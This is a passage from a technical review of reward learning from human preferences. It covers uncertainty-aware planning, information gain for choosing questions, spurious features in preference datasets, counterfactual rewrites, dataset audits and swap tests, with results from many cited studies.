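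No training map contains lava, so the weight a proxy puts on lava doesn't affect the result and drops out of the formula. The robot is left with its prior, which includes the possibility that lava is terrible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then have it plan for the worst reward among samples from its beliefs, so it goes round the lava. The inference keeps the robot uncertain about lava without teaching it that lava is bad, and the pessimistic planning makes it cautious. The robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, as the researchers point out.

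In simulations, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. They also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree because one gave the same reading for lava as for the target. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The method still worked well when the reward was fitted directly to those measurements. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes classified it as the target.

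### Choosing the reference point

The pessimistic robot needs a reference point too, because rewards are only meaningful relative to one another. Suppose it can stay put or move, and moving is either 3 better than staying or 1 worse, depending on which reward is right. If staying counts as 0 under both rewards, the worst case for moving is −1, so the robot stays. If moving counts as 0 instead, the worst case for staying is −3, so the robot moves, even though its beliefs are the same.

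Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the starting state, the average behaviour on the training maps, and the other trajectories available. Average training behaviour worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

Doing nothing is a natural default reference point because it usually takes the least effort, but using it can hide a motive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who can either save George or ruin a new pair of shoes to save both Tom and Jim, and who chooses to save George. This person intends only to save George when the reference point is doing nothing, but also intends to keep the shoes clean when it is saving Tom and Jim, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the moral choice. An observer who wants to find selfish motives therefore has to include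 the unselfish option in the comparison.

The best comparison set doesn't always include every option. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assess blame by comparing what a person did with everything the person could have done, but this works badly for praise. Nobody would praise Bob for leaving Tom alone, even though Bob could have shot him. For praise, they therefore compare the act only with a default.

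Definitions of harm have the same difficulty. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) makes the default action part of the question and warns that this action may be something other than inaction. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of utility.

The reference point can reasonably vary when we are answering a particular question about blame or harm. A learner that will act on the inferred goal in other situations has less freedom to choose its reference point. If the reference point is the other job, the man intended only to impress his girlfriend. A robot that took this to be everything he wanted might find him an unpaid job that impresses her, worth 2 to him, and turn down the paid job that pleases his parents, worth 6.

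## How to choose comparisons that separate possible goals

The robot could have learned more by offering the man two jobs that both impress his girlfriend but pay differently. His choice would have shown whether he also cares about money. A learner that can ask questions can design its comparison sets this way instead of relying on whatever options turn up.

### Volume removal and information gain

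To pick a good question, a robot can predict how the person would answer it under each candidate reward.

Volume removal, a popular method, picks the question whose answer should eliminate the most probability from the candidate goals. Its score is 1 − Σ p(q)², where p(q) is the probability of answer q, averaged over the candidates. The score is highest when all answers are equally likely, but answers can also be equally likely because the options are nearly the same. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal would have it ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The paper proves that a question with identical options gets the highest possible score, although its answer reveals nothing.

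They recommend information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | reward)].

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. E averages over the candidate rewards. The formula takes the learner's uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the part that would remain if the learner knew the reward.

In the earlier example, answer A is correct and polite, B is only polite, C is only correct, and D is neither. Hypothesis 1 is that the person values only correctness, and hypothesis 2 is that they value only politeness. Each has a prior probability of 0.5, and b is 1.

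| Question | Probability of the first answer under hypothesis 1 | Probability of the first answer under hypothesis 2 | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.731 | 0.5 | 0.473 | 0.041 |
| A or D | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.393 | 0 |
| B or C | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| A or a copy of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the comparison between A and B, the average probability of choosing A is 0.616, which gives an entropy of 0.961 bits. The entropy is 0.840 bits under hypothesis 1 and 1 bit under hypothesis 2, an average of 0.920 bits. The information gain is the difference, 0.041 bits. In the comparison between A and D, both hypotheses predict the same probability, so the entropy is 0.840 bits whether or not the learner knows which hypothesis is true, and the gain is zero.

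The best question asks the person to choose between B and C, which forces them to give up either correctness or politeness. It is almost four times as useful as asking them to choose between A and B. Volume removal gives the question about B and C the same score as a question about two copies of A.

These values depend on which hypotheses the learner considers. If it adds a third hypothesis, that the person cares about neither feature, and gives all three hypotheses equal weight, the value of A or D becomes 0.037 bits.

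In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal. Users also found the information-gain questions easier. Bıyık and colleagues also derive a stopping rule, which ends the questioning once no question's information gain exceeds the penalty for asking it. Letting people answer "about equal" removes the incentive to ask about identical options. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that information gain still led to significantly faster learning than volume removal when that answer was available.

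### Planning the questions in advance

Information gain needs the answer to one question before it picks the next. Optimal design instead decides beforehand what share of the questions each comparison should get, so many annotators can work at once. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, apply it to preference data. For pairs, the design depends on the matrix

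V = Σ π(i)·zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where zᵢ is the difference in features between the two responses in comparison i, and π(i) is its share of the questions. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of V, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. A G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any one comparison. A theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that the two designs are the same, and Mukherjee and colleagues extend it to longer lists of responses.

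An optimal design improves most on equal shares when most of the available comparisons are alike. Suppose 99 of 100 possible comparisons test one feature and the last tests another. If 1,000 judgements were split equally among the comparisons, only 10 would be about the second feature. An optimal design would give each feature 500.

For answers A to D, the optimal design uses half the questions to compare A with D and half to compare B with C. The person's choices between A and D show the sum of the two weights, and their choices between B and C show the difference. Comparing A with D couldn't separate hypotheses 1 and 2, but it is useful here because the design allows for the person valuing both features, so both weights have to be estimated.

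Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that these designs use labels on comparisons where the preferred response is already clear. Suppose the learner estimates one reward gap at 2 ± 1 and another at 0.2 ± 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but only the second leaves doubt about which response is better. Zhao and Jun therefore divide the uncertainty by the size of the gap, which gives 0.5 for the first comparison and 2.5 for the second. Their methods needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic data. However, they use those labels on close calls, where getting the order wrong usually matters least.

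### Why reducing uncertainty may not expose a spurious feature

A learner that is confident but wrong can undervalue the comparison that would best reveal its mistake. If earlier data have misled it into giving hypothesis 2 a probability of 0.99, its estimate of the information gain from comparing B with C falls from 0.160 bits to 0.007.

No selection method can separate correctness from politeness if every available response is either A or D. Selecting by information gain also treats all uncertainty about the reward alike, so it may favour a question about a harmless detail over one about the feature that would cause trouble later.

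*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests how much active selection helps. Its benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, has six small grid tasks, each with a spurious feature. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Agents that go straight to the goal and stop there always end with calm water, so a learner may conclude that calm water is the goal. In the other three, a feature such as the goal's position or the key's colour matches the goal 90 percent of the time in training but not in testing.

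The proposed method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of trajectories. It picks the trajectory whose rank should be most informative about the reward, then finds that rank by requesting comparisons with trajectories already on the list. Once a trajectory is ranked, IMPEC can infer how it compares with every other one on the list without further queries. A baseline compared random pairs, and two other methods chose individual pairs by information gain or volume removal. The table shows the average true return over five seeds for policies trained on each learned reward.

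| Task | Random pairs | Information gain | Volume removal | IMPEC | p-value, IMPEC against random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 12.90 | 7.33 | 14.66 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 5.34 | 4.06 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 13.33 | 9.75 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moves | 3.51 | 3.60 | 4.66 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 | 9.93 | 10.80 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

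Information gain did worse on average than random pairs in four of the six tasks, and neither it nor volume removal did significantly better than random pairs in any task. IMPEC did best in five tasks, but Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". Most of the difference came from how often a run learned the spurious goal. On the lava task, the standard deviation between seeds was 12.83 for random pairs and 1.97 for IMPEC.

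In a further test with 25 seeds, IMPEC failed twice and random pairs failed six times. IMPEC failed four times without active selection and six times without the ranking, so the ranking may matter more than the choice of what to ask, though these counts are small too. A ranked list links trajectories that separate pairs would leave unconnected. But one wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong place and so mislabel many pairs, and the simulated people in these tests made few mistakes.

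Using more random comparisons also helped. Some runs still failed with 900, three times IMPEC's total, but with 1,500 the results varied about as little as IMPEC's.

### Which pairs to label for a language model

Active selection has had mixed results with language models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models with up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of the models' own responses. Their active method picked the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. It gave little or no improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to work well.

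The active method did make training more stable for Gemma-2B, the least stable model. With random pairs, some runs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points under one judge and 12 under another. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. Because Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, others may do better.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing two responses from a pool written by 30 models. For most methods, a language model then judged which of the two was better. The researchers used each resulting dataset to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT by DPO and to train a reward model. This table shows some of the gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

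| How the pair was chosen | Average gain on four benchmarks after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain which is better (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that may be the best (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Large Qwen model over small one (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| One likely to be good, one likely to be bad (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
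| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |

For DPO, choosing the most uncertain pair worked worse than choosing at random. Methods that look for the best response also did badly, because they often paired two strong answers. DRTS and DeltaUCB, which Melikidze and colleagues designed to find pairs with large gaps in quality, did well for both DPO and reward models. 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs gave better DPO results than 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on a full dataset chosen without active selection. DeltaQwen had the best DPO average but by far the worst reward model, perhaps because all its pairs came from the same two models.

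Zhao and Jun's advice to ask about close calls seems to conflict with these results because the two studies measure different things. Zhao and Jun want the right order for every pair and can ask about the same kind of pair many times. Melikidze and colleagues collect one label per prompt, and a single label on a close call is mostly noise.

But in the four-answer example, the pair with the largest gap, A and D, did not help separate hypotheses 1 and 2. Pairs with large gaps may therefore improve a model's benchmark scores but reveal little about which feature led to the preference.

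### How many candidates to generate

When developers make pairs by picking the best of N responses, they must choose N and the source of the responses. A larger N widens the margins between rewards but lowers connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a larger N when labels are scarce, because each pair then gives a clearer signal. When labels are easy to get and generating responses uses most of the resources, they recommend a smaller N and more pairs. In their UltraFeedback experiment, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 (32,768 responses) gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2 (16,384 responses).

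This advice assumes that picking the best of N takes about as much effort as giving one label. Pukdee and colleagues say it takes at most log₂ N pairwise comparisons, or four when N is 16. But four is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament among 16 responses, which takes 15 comparisons. At 15 comparisons each, 2,048 pairs would need 30,720 comparisons, far more than the 8,192 needed with N = 2. A large N saves human effort only if people can spot the best candidate quickly, as they might with images.

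Their other rule is that developers should generate candidates whose quality falls between that of the responses they most need to tell apart. The learned gap between two responses grows faster with N when the generator often produces responses of intermediate quality. For safety, these would be mediocre answers, better than harmful ones and worse than acceptable ones. For reasoning, they would be nearly correct solutions.

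Pukdee and colleagues tested this by making responses in one range of scores more or less common before picking the best of four. As they predicted, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy on safety data, and adding high-scoring ones reduced it. On school maths problems, removing middling responses improved accuracy, which seems to contradict the rule. They attribute this to the generator's strength, since even its middling responses scored above most of the wrong answers in the test. To apply the rule, a developer has to know where the important responses fall in the generator's range of scores.

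### Changing one feature at a time

To find out whether length matters, a developer can ask judges to compare two answers that differ only in length. If the judges consider them equally good, the developer can record a tie, which trains the reward model to give each answer a 50 percent chance of winning. Even if the correct answer is longer in all the other pairs, the tie pushes the weight on length towards zero and leaves correctness to explain the other choices.

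Natural responses rarely differ in just one way, so researchers ask a language model to rewrite a response with one feature changed. The rewrite can introduce other differences, though. A model asked to add jargon to an answer may also correct its spelling and smooth its style. If jargon lowers the answer's reward by 1 and the smoother style raises it by 0.6, jargon appears to lower the reward by only 0.4 when the original is compared with the rewrite.

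*RATE* (2024) corrects for the change in style that rewriting causes by using two rewrites. The language model first adds the jargon, then rewrites that version to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions cancels the change in style if it is equal in both. If the second rewrite smooths the answer by a further 0.2, the estimated loss is 1.2 instead of 1. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method to make the pairs on which people and reward models disagreed about jargon and vagueness.

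Automatic checks can remove some bad rewrites. *DynaCF* (2026) discards rewrites that share too few words or word pieces with the original. In some domains, it also discards rewrites that change a number. It sets stricter limits for maths and code, where a small edit can make a correct answer wrong. But a rewrite that only adds "not" to a sentence would pass a check on shared words while reversing the meaning. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first checks that a feature applies to the response and finds the passage that shows it, so that the rewriting model can leave the rest unchanged. Two language models then score how well each rewrite changes only its target, but they may overlook the same flaws as the model that wrote the rewrite.

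Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained reward models on rewritten responses. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and added the feature to the rejected one. After training on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5 percent of tests, down from 39.4 percent. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. Before the training, the reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the training overcorrected.

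If the response with jargon loses every comparison, the reward model is likely to learn that jargon is bad, when the developer may only want it to stop favoring jargon. Training on ties, where neither response is preferred, avoids this problem. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) estimates how much each possible tie would reduce a model's reliance on spurious features and trains on the most useful few. Unlike selecting comparisons by information gain, this method targets the mistake the developer is worried about, but it needs responses that differ in the spurious features and are otherwise equally good.

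A developer may not know which features are spurious. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model list the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrite answers to make one quality better or worse. To teach the reward model to ignore other features, they also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties. Neither answer is useful for that question, so differences in length or style shouldn't affect the reward. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4 percent, and accuracy on its safety questions by up to 13.2 percent.

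Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites are imperfect and that improving one quality may change spurious features, such as when a clearer answer is also longer. The ties should counteract this, but a large neural network could learn to ignore length only when both answers are off topic. The better test scores suggest that at least some of the training carries over to ordinary questions.

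### Asking which feature mattered

A developer can ask people for their reasons instead of changing the responses. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used pairs of mushrooms that differed in up to six features, such as colour, shape and weight. People said which mushroom they preferred and which features had mattered. The learner treated the features a person didn't mention as irrelevant, and created new pairs by swapping those features between the two mushrooms while keeping the person's choice the same.

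If two mushrooms differ in all six features and someone mentions only colour and shape, the learner can create 15 new pairs by swapping some or all of the other four features between the mushrooms. Swapping also breaks up misleading correlations. When someone prefers a longer, correct answer and gives correctness as the reason, the learner can add a pair in which the correct answer is the shorter one. If it does this for every pair, length no longer predicts which answer people prefer.

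In a study about choosing mushrooms with 36 participants, rewards learned from choices and descriptions together were more accurate than rewards learned from choices alone, especially when only a few features mattered. Describing the important features wasn't significantly slower or more frustrating than just choosing, but with only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in effort. Comparing the mushrooms feature by feature did take longer and was more frustrating.

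The participants also knew exactly which features mattered, because the researchers had given them reward functions to follow. People judging real answers may not know why they prefer one. When they explain their choice, they may also leave out an important feature because both options have it. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only the values that appear in the pair. Swapping is also much harder in text, because two answers' politeness can't be exchanged as easily as two mushrooms' colours. The learner would again have to rely on rewritten answers, with the side effects of rewriting.

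### Finding out what a demonstrator could have done

A learner watching a demonstration is often unsure which options the person had. In the earlier lava example, a person crossed 9 squares of lava to avoid crossing 10, but the learner assumed the alternative routes crossed 5 and 0 squares. It therefore concluded, with odds of about 8,000 to 1, that the person liked lava.

A more careful learner could treat both choice sets as possible. If it gives each a probability of one half, the probability of the demonstration under a given reward is the average of its probabilities under the two sets. That average is 0.37 if the person dislikes lava and 0.63 if they like it, so the odds in favour of liking lava fall from 8,000:1 to 1.7:1.

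The learner could then ask whether the person could have taken a route without lava. If the answer is no, the learner can drop the imaginary set, and the odds become 2.7 to 1 that the person dislikes lava. If yes, the original conclusion was right. This question gives about half a bit of information about the person's goal, more than three times as much as asking about B or C in the four-answer example.

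Considering several sets isn't enough without such a question, because more demonstrations of the same kind would make the learner surer of the wrong goal. If the person demonstrates the same route ten times, the odds that they like lava rise to 19 to 1. Under the Boltzmann choice rule with b at 1, someone who dislikes lava would take the 10-square route by mistake about a quarter of the time, so ten identical demonstrations fit the imaginary set better.

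The robot should ask what the peanut shopper considered as well as what was possible, because the shopper could have bought the cheaper packet but never noticed it. People may misremember what they considered, or claim to have rejected an option they overlooked. The learner can allow for such mistakes by treating the answer as uncertain evidence about the choice set.

The learner could also ask for a demonstration in a different environment. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) gives a rule for choosing among possible requests, including this kind. The rule compares the least helpful result each request could produce and picks the request whose result would still narrow the possible rewards most. A robot unsure about lava might ask for a demonstration on a map with only two routes, both easy to see and follow. The robot would then know the person's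 choice set instead of having to guess it by generating similar or simpler movements.

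## How to check what a comparison set can teach

Some robots can ask for a new demonstration, but most language model developers train on comparisons that somebody else has already collected. They can still check what those comparisons contain and, after training, what the reward model has learned from them.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences its annotators express. A dataset can measure a preference only if the two responses in at least some of its pairs differ in the relevant feature. If the responses in every pair share the same view, whether secular or traditional, the dataset can't show which view people prefer, however many annotators label it.

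### Finding the features that vary

Movva and colleagues' method starts with the responses alone. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and for each pair of responses, the method subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. Each feature captures one way the responses in that dataset tend to differ.

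A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the description if the results don't correlate reliably with the feature. About 20 of the 32 features passed this test in an average dataset.

Only the last step, a logistic regression, uses the annotators' choices. It estimates how much more or less often a response with a given feature wins, after controlling for length.

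The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. What each dataset could measure depended heavily on how its developers had generated the responses. For example, annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models sampled independently, and the responses differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model would discuss a topic such as abortion at all. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. A developer can run this check before paying anyone to label the pairs.

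### What the annotators' choices express

The table shows some of the features that predicted people's choices.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, where users vote on models' answers | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
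| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Movva and colleagues also had a language model look for a dozen general features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Some features had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes, for example, helped a response win on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets for training, so the resulting reward may match neither group's preferences.

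Community Alignment's annotators may have disliked mentions of sustainability because they were off topic. In the examples, the responses raised it where nobody had asked about it, as in advice on what to wear to a formal event. A general dislike of environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75 percent of the annotators describe themselves as politically centre or left. But a reward model trained on their choices could learn to mark down sustainability even when it is relevant.

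Movva and colleagues tested whether their features explain the choices. Predictions from the features scored 0.67 on average, where 0.5 is guessing, and a reward model trained on the same data scored 0.77. The features did nearly as well as the reward model on LMArena (0.70 against 0.72) but much worse on HH-RLHF (0.59 against 0.79), so an audit of HH-RLHF by this method misses most of what a reward model can learn from it. Some annotators had written down their reasons, and 60 percent of those explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features.

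The regression finds correlations, so a feature that predicts choices may not be the reason for them. Embeddings also probably don't capture whether an answer is correct, which is one reason the researchers left out maths and coding questions.

### Relabelling and filtering

On LMArena, refusal was the feature with the largest effect, and its strongest examples were pairs where one response refused a toxic request and the other complied. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original data got 8.9 percent of RewardBench 2's safety questions right, when guessing would get 25 percent. A model trained on the data with the swapped pairs got 46.2 percent, with no clear loss on other kinds of question.

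The same change raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 112 points in model rankings based on LMArena votes and moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points.

LMArena users tended to reject responses that avoided sexual content, perhaps because many of those responses were refusals. To check this explanation, the researchers filtered out every pair in which either response refused (8.8 percent of the data), and the effect didn't change.

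Relabelling is a reasonable way to make a model safer, but the original labels were accurate: users did prefer the unsafe answers, and the developer overruled them. Swapping labels on the sustainability pairs would teach the model to add irrelevant advice, so it would be better to add prompts to which sustainability is relevant.

### Compressing preferences into principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that turns labelled pairs into a short list of written principles. A language model reads each pair and suggests rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar rules, keeps one from each group and has a language model apply it to the data. The final list contains the rules that best reproduce the recorded choices.

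To validate a list of principles, the researchers give it to a language model and measure how often the model's choices agree with the annotators'. In one test, they reversed all the labels in a dataset of 648 comparisons, then used half to find the principles and half to test them. The model agreed with the reversed labels 34 percent of the time without the principles and 61 percent with them.

With the original labels, the principles made little difference because the model already shared most of the annotators' preferences. High agreement on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that the principles explain anything. Several lists of principles may also fit equally well, and possibly none of them is what the annotators had in mind.

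The method can still uncover biases. A rule favouring overly long responses matched about 57 percent of the choices it applied to on Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name) and 58 percent on PRISM. A rule favouring neutrality over information matched 58 percent on PRISM but 41 percent on Chatbot Arena.

Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking ten features from theirs and ten principles from the other for each dataset. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles captured LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. But in a regression that included both sets, the principles did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, with eight significant predictors to the features' four. The two methods can therefore complement each other, though Inverse Constitutional AI isn't designed to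 show which preferences a dataset could have measured.

### Metrics for a whole dataset

Simpler checks reduce a dataset to a few numbers. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) measures three properties of a set of labelled pairs: how much a reward model's accuracy improves with more data, how well that accuracy holds up when some labels are wrong, and how similar the two responses in each pair are. The paper validates these metrics by training reward models of several sizes on four datasets.

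More data often didn't improve scores on RewardBench. Pairs with less similar responses helped the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

Reward models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy after researchers reversed 30 percent of the labels at random, because the better response still won most comparisons. For example, if people prefer one response 90 percent of the time, the reversals reduce that to 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66 percent. The model still ranks that response higher, but with less confidence.

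This tolerance of random errors is little evidence that a learner will tolerate systematic ones. When Movva and colleagues reversed only 1,000 pairs, all concerning refusals, safety accuracy changed by 37 percentage points. The similarity score is also limited because it measures how much two responses differ, but not which feature differs.

Comparing averages can also miss differences between chosen and rejected responses. Oprea and Bâra report that chosen responses in their data average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, with nearly identical refusal rates. Yet adding length, refusal and a few other features improved their predictions considerably.

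Counting who wrote the responses is sometimes enough to reveal a problem. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset in which an expert wrote the accepted answer in 4,899 of 5,386 pairs (91 percent), while the rejected answers came from several models. A reward model could do well on these pairs by recognising expert writing.

A simple classifier can test for less obvious giveaways. In *More is Less*, such a classifier easily separated GPT-4o's chosen responses from the trained model's own rejected ones, and pairs of this kind weakened safety training. Easy separation is a warning but doesn't prove a fault, because good and bad answers should differ in some way.

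### Letting people correct the inference

An audit can also consult the person whose preferences the model is inferring. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, start with a collection of unlabeled options. A language model gives reasons for choosing each option in a pair, then condenses them into named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. The method finds a direction in the embedding space for each dimension and learns from a person's choices how much weight they give each one. After each choice, people see what the model has inferred and can correct it.

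The researchers tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, each making 20 choices. The model predicted choices better when restricted to the named dimensions than when restricted to the same number of random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The next table shows how much people's corrections added to that.

| How people corrected the inferences | Gain in accuracy, dilemmas (points) | Gain in accuracy, films (points) |
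|---|---|---|
| Keeping or removing each one | 4.5 | −0.7 |
| Choosing a level, from "skip" to "love" | 2.3 | 2.6 |

In all four cases, people preferred the summary of their tastes that used their corrections, even in the case where the corrections didn't improve accuracy. A person's approval of a description therefore isn't enough to validate it. The method can also miss preferences outside its named dimensions. For language model responses, 15 dimensions covered only 6 percent of the variation in the embeddings.

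*RightDiff* (2026) uses written explanations to train the reward model. For each pair, a large language model lists the differences and marks which ones matter. The researchers discard an explanation if its conclusion contradicts the recorded label. This removes some bad explanations, but it may also remove correct explanations where the label was wrong.

### Changing one feature

Christian and colleagues found that what a reward model learns depends partly on the language model it started from. Even a thorough audit of the pairs therefore doesn't establish what the reward model learned, so a developer has to test it directly.

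A developer can use the double rewrites from *RATE* to measure how one feature affects the reward. The researchers tested the method by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimating how an opening vowel affected the reward. The true effect should be about zero. Comparing the original reviews made an opening vowel appear to lower the reward. Comparing each original with a single rewrite did too, because rewriting also fixed the typos. With two rewrites, the estimate stayed near zero however many typos the reviews contained.

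In popular reward models, length had a much smaller effect when measured with two rewrites than in a plain comparison of long and short responses. Some of the apparent length bias therefore came from the test responses, not the reward models.

The estimate can be wrong if the side effects of rewriting interact with the feature being tested, even when those effects are equal in both directions. The method also measures an average, so it could miss a feature that raises the reward on some prompts and lowers it on others. It can only test features the developer has already thought of.

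### Swapping the negatives

To find out what the rejected responses contribute, a developer can replace them, keep everything else the same and retrain. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, using DPO on programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 24,248 prompts. Each chosen response was a working program written by GPT-4o. The rejected programs from all the main sources had failed at least one test, so every version of the data paired a correct chosen program with an incorrect rejected one.

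The source of the negatives still mattered. The 14-billion-parameter model's programs passed 59.7 percent of the time when the negatives came from the original model of the same size, and 63.3 percent when they came from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Mixtures of the two gave results in between.

Cai and colleagues also used altered negatives to find out where the benefit came from:

- Gibberish of the same length did little more than further training on the chosen responses alone, except in the smallest model.
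- Real programs moved to the wrong prompts did better than gibberish at every model size, by up to 1.28 points.
- Those same programs with their code shuffled into nonsense also did better than gibberish, by up to 0.73 points.

These controls suggest that part of the benefit of failed programs does not come from teaching a model to avoid particular mistakes, since that part remains when the programs answer a different question or no longer run.

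A swap test can find only the changes it measures. In *More is Less*, seven ways of building pairs from the same 10,000 general prompts left Llama-3.1-8B's average on five benchmarks between 56 and 58 percent. On safety prompts, varying the source of the responses in similar ways led to very different jailbreak rates. Those experiments often changed the chosen responses too, so they don't isolate the effect of the negatives the way Cai and colleagues' experiments do.

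Retraining also changes the result by chance. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports on ten reward models trained on the same data from the same frozen language model. The variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model with b at 1, a response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88 percent chance of being preferred. Developers should train several models on each set of negatives. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point on a benchmark, the difference between two sets has a standard error of 1.4 points with one run per set, and 0.6 points when five runs per set are averaged.

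### Comparing rewards on new behaviour

Reward models that agree on pairs like their training data may disagree on other pairs. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes 25 reward models that were similarly accurate on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data, especially when they started from differently pretrained models. The disagreement grew as language models were trained to maximise the rewards. Where several reward models disagree, the training pairs probably haven't settled what to reward. Agreement is less informative, because all the models may have learned the same spurious feature.

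*RMGAP* (2026) offers a more specific test. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles and, for each response, three prompts that make it the best choice. A reward model that always favours the same style would choose correctly for only three of each item's twelve prompts.

For rewards in simulated environments, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces EPIC, a distance that compares two reward functions without training a policy on either. It treats rewards as identical if they differ only in ways that can't change the best behaviour, such as the shift that left the commuter's choices unchanged. In experiments, a learned reward's distance from the true one predicted how well policies trained on it performed, even in new environments. Without the true reward, a developer can only measure how far apart two learned rewards are, and both could be wrong.

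### What the recorded comparisons leave out

The sparse autoencoder learns only from differences within the pairs, so it doesn't list features that never varied there. It can also miss features that the embeddings didn't capture, as with correctness. Developers therefore need to make their own list of features that matter and check the pairs for each one.

Features that always vary together are harder to spot. If every pair compares a correct, polite answer with one that is neither, the autoencoder will probably find one feature that combines correctness and politeness. The language model's description of that feature might cover only politeness, and the regression would then seem to show that people value politeness.

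Records of demonstrations and purchases may not include the alternatives. Even a shop's stock records could show only that the cheaper packet of peanuts was for sale, not whether the shopper noticed it.

### A procedure for checking preference pairs

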